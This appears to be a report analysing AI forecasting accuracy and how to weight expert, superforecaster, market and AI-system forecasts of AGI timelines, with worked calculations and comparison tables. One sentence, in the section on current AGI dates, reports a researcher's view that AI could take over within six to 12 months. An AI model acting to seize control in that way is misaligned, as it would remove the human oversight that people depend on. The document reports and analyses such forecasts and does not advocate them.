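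Specialists who see the obstacles should also be less confident than people who only hear about the results. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argues that people closer to a technology are not always more confident in it. His best-known case is the accuracy of nuclear missiles. A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), summarises his finding that the people who produced the knowledge were often less sure of it than those who relied on it. The least sure were people opposed to the missiles, such as the 1964 presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, who wanted more money for bombers. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the people one step away are at the bottom of the trough.

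The Challenger disaster fits this pattern, because engineers at Morton Thiokol doubted the space shuttle's booster seals and their managers overruled them. AI company leaders' bold public forecasts may be another example. But on LEAP, the group forecasts of computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers were similar, although some of these groups work much more closely with the technology than others.

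The blog post objects that MacKenzie's graph puts politics and distance from the engineering on one axis. Goldwater's doubts came from both. Myanna Lahsen raises a different problem in a study of climate models. Many people both build and use the models, so it is hard to say who is close and who is one step away. She also found that builders were sometimes worse than users at identifying a model's shortcomings, which suggests that closeness can make people overlook faults as well as notice them.

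Doubt does not necessarily make a forecast late. A researcher who is unsure about a date should give a wide range that includes early years as well as late ones. MacKenzie studied confidence in existing missiles, not dates for future ones. In the 2015 survey of wind specialists, the leading experts expected larger cost reductions than the rest and were closer to the truth. If close knowledge of the obstacles were the main cause of late forecasts, the leading experts should have been the most pessimistic.

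### Caution and reputation

Scientists may look more foolish for predicting a breakthrough that doesn't arrive than for missing one that many of their colleagues also missed. Researchers could therefore report later dates than they believe, or demand more evidence before they believe a dramatic advance is coming.

The best evidence that specialists can be too cautious in forecasting their own field comes from climate science. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The IPCC also left out the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release, so its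 projections of warming may be too low. Brysse and colleagues think that scientists value restraint and want stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. They call the result "erring on the side of least drama" and think critics' attacks on climate scientists may have encouraged it.

This explanation is plausible and the pattern is real, but the projections don't show anyone's motives. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge other possible causes, such as a climate system that responds in sudden steps. The IPCC's first report also projected more warming than occurred, although the people who wrote it presumably had the same scientific values.

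AI forecasts provide a rough test of whether academic reputation makes experts too cautious. If it did, academic computer scientists should give more cautious forecasts than people in industry, but LEAP found little difference. LEAP also pays for accuracy and reports mainly group results, which gives researchers less reason to protect their reputations, yet the experts' forecasts for mathematics and programming were too low. Reputation may affect what researchers say in public more than what they write in a survey. That would fit Jacob Steinhardt's impression that experts sounded more sceptical in conversation than they later proved to be in the XPT.

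### Steady growth that looks slow

One of two errors Todd identifies behind his own forecasts was misreading benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

Scores can't keep doubling, because they stop at 100%. A common approximation is an S-shaped curve on which the odds of solving a problem double at each step. A score that starts at 2% then goes

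2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%.

Someone who saw the first two-point gain and expected the same gain at every step would forecast 18% at the end instead of 84%. Gains in percentage points are largest in the middle of the range, so benchmark scores can barely move for years and then rise quickly, even though the underlying pace hasn't changed.

Todd's other error was about the pace of progress. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and he often forecast something halfway between. The faster trend continued. A middle forecast can be reasonable when two trends are equally likely, so this was partly bad luck, but his ranges should have covered both. Three of his five LEAP forecasts stayed within their ranges or were on course to, but the other two, both about benchmarks, were much too low. Todd says his forecasts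 improved after he corrected both errors in late 2025. He could learn from his errors faster than Japan's survey respondents could because benchmark results arrive every few months.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey made a related mistake about Cybench, a benchmark built from hacking contests. AI beat their median forecast by 20 percentage points. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen of them and suggests two main reasons for the error. Some wrote about how hard the problems were instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. This second group may have judged the technology correctly but misjudged what companies would report.

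Misreading growth does not explain all the errors in that survey. Many respondents understood that AI companies' revenue was growing exponentially, but they expected it to double or triple in 2025, and it rose about 4.8 times. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, was too high. Some respondents had expected a score of about 90%, arguing that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve.

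The explanation also applies to non-specialists. If anything, specialists should be less prone to the error because they look at logarithmic charts more often. The XPT's experts did forecast benchmarks more accurately than the superforecasters did.

### What base rates miss

Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecaster Dan Mayland did this for the Millennium Prize Problems. The seven problems were on average about a hundred years old and mathematicians had solved one, which is one solution in about 700 problem-years. With six problems left, the chance that one of them is solved would be about 0.9% a year, or about 4% over five years.

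AI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The base rate described how fast people solve such problems, but forecasters now had to predict how fast machines would. Mayland partly recognized this and made a forecast for 2030 far above the base rate, mainly because Demis Hassabis had said Google DeepMind was close to a solution. The median superforecaster's forecast was also well above the base rate.

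A simple calculation shows why this method produces late forecasts when a trend speeds up. Suppose an event has a 5% chance if the old pace continues and a 50% chance if progress accelerates, and a forecaster thinks acceleration has a one-in-five chance. The forecast should be

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%.

If progress accelerates, the forecaster will look much too cautious on every question that depends on it. But if only one field in five accelerates, 14% is exactly right across all five. Most bold claims about technology concern fields that don't speed up, which may be why superforecasters came closer than the experts on green hydrogen and carbon capture. A forecaster who gives up base rates after one fast decade in AI will predict progress that is too fast in other fields.

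This habit can change. By 2026, LEAP's superforecasters predicted that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than its experts predicted.

### Private knowledge and commercial interest

People at AI companies see results before anyone else does, and they benefit if investors and customers expect rapid progress. Both would make their forecasts more optimistic than other people's, so readers can't tell from a single bold statement whether early access or self-interest explains it. Mayland said that a question about mathematics had turned into one about whether Hassabis was "a serious person or not".

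Private knowledge should make insiders' forecasts more accurate, while commercial interest should make their dates too early. In Todd's comparison, company leaders were too optimistic but more accurate than most people without a commercial interest, which suggests that both factors affected their forecasts.

Private knowledge seems to help only with forecasts of the near future. A week before OpenAI's model solved one of the prize problems, the company's researchers did not expect it to solve any. At Google, employees who traded in prediction markets on their own projects were too optimistic and made no reliable profit. They had no stake in a competing forecast and the prizes were mostly small, so attachment to one's own work may bias forecasts as much as money does. Armstrong recommended choosing experts who are not involved in the situation, which would avoid both biases but also exclude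 the people with the newest information.

### What a machine can do and who will use it

Specialists can also be right about a technology and wrong about how quickly people will adopt it. LEAP asked what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027. The share in late 2024 was about 0.27%. Mayland forecast 2.2%, which would require the share to double every year, and the median expert forecast 7.3%, which would require it to triple every year. Mayland suspected that the experts had given too little weight to factories, regulators and the need to expand city by city. He compared AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. The question is still open, so his forecast may prove too low.

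Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists overlooked that a machine that reads scans well doesn't replace a radiologist until hospitals reorganise their work. This fits Wise's audit, in which predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

Recent evidence on adoption is more mixed. AI Digest's respondents expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. According to Todd, most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. If forecasters were confusing capability with adoption, they should have overestimated all three. Epoch AI suggests a simpler explanation, that forecasts of real-world effects were poor because forecasters had less good data to extrapolate than they had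 for benchmarks.

### Optimism that looks like skill

A group can forecast well in a fast period without understanding the technology. Suppose optimists give every proposed advance a 70% chance of arriving on time and pessimists give every one a 30% chance. If seven in ten arrive on time, the optimists' Brier score is 0.21 and the pessimists' is 0.37 (lower is better). If only three in ten do, the scores are reversed. In either case one group looks much more expert, although neither can tell which advances are more likely to arrive.

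People who expect a field to move quickly have more reason to join it and to answer surveys about it. AI Digest recruited participants mainly from its own followers, and many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism, where people often expect powerful AI soon. Good scores for forecasting AI benchmarks could therefore be due to who took part.

The AI Digest results give some evidence that optimism alone did not produce the good scores. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. However, the comparison covers only one year. Also, 90% of all respondents expected such machines by 2040, so even the less optimistic group was far more optimistic than most AI researchers.

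A group with real insight should be able to tell which advances will come soon and which will take longer. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did poorly on this, since they expected machines to fold laundry before writing simple programs. The XPT's experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about AI, hydrogen and carbon capture, but they were more accurate only on AI and less accurate on the other two.

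## How to weight the sources when forecasting transformative AI

A group can score well on recent AI questions because it understands the technology or simply because it is optimistic, and for most groups nobody can yet tell which. Anyone who needs a single probability for transformative AI still has to decide how much to trust each source.

### Ways of combining forecasts

The simplest method is to average all the sources' probabilities with equal weights. This is hard to improve on when the sources have few scored questions in common, because weights based on a handful of results mostly reflect luck. Equal weighting works badly when many of the sources are poor. In a Metaculus tournament between AI forecasting bots and ten professional human forecasters, a pool of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a pool of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points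 below them (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for giving specialists different weights, which engineers have used to assess risks such as nuclear accidents. Each specialist first answers about ten test questions whose answers the organiser knows. For each question, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If a specialist is calibrated, the true answers should fall into the four resulting bands about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organiser calculates how often a calibrated specialist would stray at least this far from that pattern by chance, and multiplies this by a measure of how narrow the specialist's ranges were. Anyone below a threshold gets no weight.

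These weights can become extreme. Suppose one specialist's ten answers split 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four bands. A calibrated person would do at least this badly 83% of the time. If a second specialist's answers split 0, 2, 3 and 5, a calibrated person would do at least that badly only 0.06% of the time. If the two specialists' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets nearly 1,400 times as much weight as the second. But suppose the second specialist's five misses all came from underestimating language models, and the organiser counts them as one miss. Six questions then remain, the 0.06% rises to 61%, and the two specialists get similar weights.

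Bayesian updating is a simpler way to turn past scores into weights. The reader multiplies their trust in each group by the probability that group gave to what happened, as in the comparison of Manifold's traders with expert forecasters on the Millennium Prize Problems. Like Cooke's method, this produces the wrong weights if the reader counts the same mistake several times.

The reader can also average log-odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). The reader averages the logarithms of the sources' odds and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 9%, this gives 3.1%, while the ordinary average is 5%. The ordinary average suits a reader who thinks one of the two sources is right but doesn't know which. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both sources have seen the same evidence and err at random around the right answer.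 It fails if any source gives a probability of zero, as Tetlock's forecasters often did about nuclear weapons and borders, because a single zero makes the combined forecast zero.

All these methods give a result within the range of the forecasts they combine. To get outside that range, the reader has to correct a whole group's forecasts for a known bias, for example by multiplying the group's odds by a constant. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, lists a "calibrated" expert forecast as well as the experts' median for six events. For forecasts of dates, the reader can lengthen or shorten the predicted wait. Todd's rule of thumb, for example, is to read six months from an AI company leader as six to 18 months.

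### Weighting the XPT's two groups

On the four AI milestones in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the experts gave the actual outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the milestones were independent, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should multiply these ratios and now favour the experts by 65 to one. But all four milestones depended on how fast language models improved. If they depended on nothing else, they amount to one piece of evidence, and a fair factor is nearer the geometric mean of the four ratios, 2.8.

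Participants in the tournament also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The table applies different weights to those two forecasts.

| How many independent questions the four milestones are worth | Factor in the experts' favour | Experts' weight | Chance of AGI by 2030 |
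|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 5.0% |
| One | 2.8 | 74% | 6.9% |
| Two | 8 | 89% | 8.1% |
| Four | 65 | 98% | 8.9% |

Varying the weights from 1 to 65 changes the forecast by less than four percentage points. The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, so weighting them by that record would keep the forecast close to 5%.

The choice of experts has a larger effect. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the 9% is the median of just five AI specialists. The median of all the experts who answered, including specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons and pandemics, was 3%. Replacing the 9% with 3% lowers the result for a factor of 2.8 from 6.9% to 2.5%. During the tournament, the spread of the AI specialists' answers to this question also roughly tripled, while the superforecasters' spread fell by 42%.

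The wording of the question affected forecasts at least as much as who answered it. Superforecasters gave a median 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and 74.8% by 2100. In a follow-up survey a few months later, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the economy as much as that would. The AI specialists were similarly inconsistent, giving 46% by 2050 on the Bostrom question and 20% by 2070 in the survey. The survey had more respondents than the original question and didn't reward accuracy, but these differences probably can't explain such a large fall.

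Some of the superforecasters' answers contradicted each other. They gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. Weighting can't fix such contradictions, so a reader would do better to ask the same group several versions of a question and treat the spread of the answers as part of the uncertainty.

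### Errors that both groups share

Weighting also can't correct an error that every group makes. A reader who trusted only the experts would still have given the four milestones an average chance of about 25%. For the Olympiad gold medal, no weighted average of the expert and superforecaster forecasts could have exceeded 8.6%.

Raising both groups' forecasts changes the combined forecast much more than reweighting the groups does. Tripling the odds would have raised the experts' average for the four milestones from 25% to 47%. Tripling the odds of AGI by 2030 raises the experts' forecast from 9% to 23% and the superforecasters' from 1% to 3%. If the experts get 2.8 times the superforecasters' weight, the combined chance rises from 6.9% to 18%, or to 39% if the odds are multiplied by ten instead of three.

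It is hard to choose the size of the shift. All four milestones happened, so a bigger multiplier always makes the corrected forecasts look better, and the best-fitting multiplier is infinite. To estimate a sensible one, researchers would need a set of AI questions that includes milestones that weren't reached. The correction also has to be specific to AI, because both XPT groups expected too much from green hydrogen and carbon capture, and a multiplier for technology in general would have made those forecasts worse.

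Adding a source with a different outlook can also move the forecast outside the range. In January 2023, about three months after the XPT closed, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. It defined AGI as a system that could pass for a highly capable human under expert questioning. Averaging this forecast equally with the experts' 9% and the superforecasters' 1% gives 14%, twice the result of the reweighting. Samotsvety had the advantage of seeing ChatGPT first, and its definition was probably easier to meet. It had also badly underestimated progress in mathematics, so reflexive optimism doesn't explain its higher figure.

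### From recent scores to distant forecasts

The weights above are based on results from 2024 and 2025, but readers want to apply them to events that may be decades away. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

The XPT can't yet show whether short-range skill helps at long range, because nobody will know who was right about 2100 until then. It also compared accuracy with estimates of risk, not with dates for AGI. Its accuracy measure covered 38 questions, from bioweapons to hydrogen prices, so a forecaster who understood language models well and hydrogen badly would have had a middling score. When the 2030 questions resolve, the institute can run a better test by checking whether the people who did well on two-year forecasts also did well on eight-year ones.

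There is still a good case for using the AI scores to set the weights. AGI by 2030 is much nearer than extinction by 2100, and, like the benchmark results, it depends largely on how fast AI models improve. Someone who thought in 2022 that a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025 was nearly impossible misjudged where the technology would be in 2025, which is the starting point for every later forecast. Equal weighting is also an assumption, and it ignores the only relevant results available.

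However, a group may predict benchmark results well simply because it expects everything to go fast. Benchmark questions also hardly cover the things that decide when AI transforms an economy, such as regulation, robots and firms' willingness to reorganise. But superforecasters' past success doesn't justify shifting weight back to them either, since Hadshar notes limited evidence of their accuracy on technical subjects or over long periods.

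A reasonable compromise is to give the scores less weight as the forecast gets longer. The length of the forecast matters in principle, but adjusting for it changes little for these two groups. If a reader thinks only half of the evidence carries over to AGI by 2030, the factor of 2.8 shrinks to its square root, about 1.7, and the combined forecast is 6.0%, one percentage point above the result with equal weights. For 2050, the experts gave 46% and the superforecasters 20.5%, which combine to 33% with equal weights and 39% with the full factor of 2.8.

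The age of the forecasts matters much more. XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and few of them would give the same answers today.

### Current dates for AGI

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

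The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047. People who quote these dates tend to leave out the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. An expert who gives an 80% chance before 2100, and puts half of that before 2050, is giving a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. By the same calculation, the experts' quartiles of 2039 and 2065 correspond to chances of 20% and 60%, so their overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians that may come from different people.

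The superforecasters' date is now slightly earlier than the experts', so a reader who gives the experts extra weight because of the XPT will get a slightly later date. The difference is too small to matter.

The AI Futures Project gives much earlier dates. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. At that point, a company would rather use only AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

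The table sets these beside the other sources. The dates for groups are medians or similar central estimates.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 2023 | AGI, left undefined | 2025 |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
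| Some AI company leaders | Early 2026 | AGI | Within one to four years |
| Prediction markets | Early 2026 | AGI, by various criteria | 2030s |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | Passing set tests, some including robotics | About 2030 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
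| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, a forecasting group | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

The rows for company leaders, markets and Metaculus come from Sarma and colleagues, who add that Metaculus's dates had moved from about 50 years away to about five. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports Sentinel's date, which was previously 2031. As far as economists could infer from interest rates in early 2023, bond investors did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

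Definitions explain part of the spread. AI could replace AI researchers in 2027 and still not meet LEAP's test for many years, because that test covers every desk job and requires a product on sale at a limited price. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a related objection to the AI Futures Project's forecast, which relies heavily on METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. Tadepalli had largely confirmed that estimate, but points out that it concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually think something else, such as the difficulty of collecting data, will hold up progress in other fields, and METR's report has no evidence on that. Tadepalli also suspects that some of the speed-up came from more computing power for experiments.

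Sarma and colleagues found that people still disagree substantially when they use the same definition and have the same information. A reader's forecast then depends heavily on how they weight the sources. Suppose LEAP's experts would give a 2% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027, which fits their 20% for a somewhat easier standard by 2039. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range is 50%. Equal weights give 26%. Weighting LEAP four times as heavily gives 12%, and weighting the AI Futures Project four times as heavily gives 40%.

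The number of people who agree with the AI Futures Project is a poor guide to how much weight its forecast deserves. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who revised their views in the same weeks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, who had been more cautious than Eliezer Yudkowsky about the Olympiad, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. But many of these people were responding to the same METR report, so their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. The AI Futures Project's own methods also share evidence. The half a dozen it lists put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028, but several start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's account of how far it has automated its own work. If those figures are too high, several of the methods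 will be wrong together.

Past errors are a better guide, but they point in opposite directions. Events in 2025 moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*, at about 75% of the scenario's pace according to a note added to the AI Futures Project's grading in July 2026. With the same correction, an event now forecast for December 2027 would happen around April 2028. But in August the project's forecasting model underestimated how much AI would speed up research, so it isn't clear that its latest forecast needs the correction.

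LEAP's experts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress, and correcting for that can change their AGI date drastically. In May 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2030, about four years later. If the trend METR reported in November also holds for that measure, AI got there in about five months, roughly a tenth of the time. One benchmark is far too little evidence for cutting the 24 years they expected for AGI to a tenth as well, which would give a date in 2028. This benchmark also covers software, where progress has been fastest. Physical tasks have taken longer than researchers expected, and many office jobs depend on things that no benchmark tests.

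Still, it seems right to move LEAP's date earlier by more than a year or two. The panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis, and before METR's November report. Its members had already raised their estimates of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Moving LEAP's date earlier and the AI Futures Project's a little later brings both closer to the dates around 2030 and in the 2030s that Metaculus and the markets gave at the start of the year. That gives some support for a central date in the early 2030s, with a real chance of AGI before 2028 and a real chance that it takes until the second half of the century. The support isn't independent, because Metaculus users and traders read the same surveys and scenarios as everyone else.

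### AI systems as forecasters

ForecastBench, a source that has become available since the XPT, is a running comparison of AI systems and people that poses 500 questions every two weeks. Half are generated from data series and ask, for example, whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over the coming months. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the best model had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The general public had fallen from second to 22nd in a year. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which implied that they would match the superforecasters around November 2026.

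AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reported that the leading AI system, built by Cassi AI, was slightly behind the superforecasters overall but ahead of them on questions from markets and forecasting platforms. If the two were equally accurate, Cassi's system would fall at least that far behind overall by chance about 41% of the time. The institute also could not rule out equal accuracy for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. It considers the results more consistent with a tie than with a win for AI. The *AIA Forecaster* paper had reported a similar tie in November 2025, but its test used questions whose answers were already known, and web searches can leak later information into such tests.

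Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises several objections to the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update them. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions concern sports, weather or financial data, where looking things up quickly is a large advantage. The institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

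Metaculus's tournament avoids the first of these problems because its professionals answer new questions each season. They beat the best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in the spring of 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last two gaps are not statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, so the best human forecasters may still have a small advantage.

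A more important objection for anyone combining sources is that AI systems may be repeating market prices. ForecastBench shows many of them the current price, and GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market on resolved questions. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly harsh because it uses a price ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw. But three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the older price.

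ForecastBench's own basic models also get most of their accuracy from the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and the superforecasters had also seen the prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

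A reader who averages a market price with an AI forecast may be counting the market twice. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions in which the AI matched the market and, according to its explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters stayed at 100% for a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but the gain on one question is tiny. A forecast of 92% has a Brier score of 0.006, where zero is perfect. Had there been no cut, the superforecasters would have had the worst possible score.

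We don't know how well AI systems forecast events many years away. Metaculus (2026) describes a spring tournament of 297 questions that all resolved between January and May, and ForecastBench's resolved questions are also mostly short-term. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that colds would be half as common in America by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that any of them is right, since all three may have relied on the same facts about failed vaccines.

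Alexander then asked both systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, set these answers aside as outside the questions the systems are good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look". The exception has some basis, since AI experts had done better than superforecasters on AI. But a reader who accepts the systems' forecasts on elections and rejects them on AI needs to have chosen that rule before seeing the answers.

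Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists sceptical of imminent superintelligence, predict that AI will never forecast events such as elections much better than trained people, because chance limits how well anyone can do. If they are right, AI will mainly make forecasting faster and cheaper. Alexander's forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8. De Neufville argues that this speed and low price make it practical to ask what would make an event more or less likely, which is too slow and expensive with human panels. An AI system's date for AGI deserves little weight of its own for now, because the system has no long-range record and, when it searches for evidence, will probably find the forecasts from LEAP, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project.
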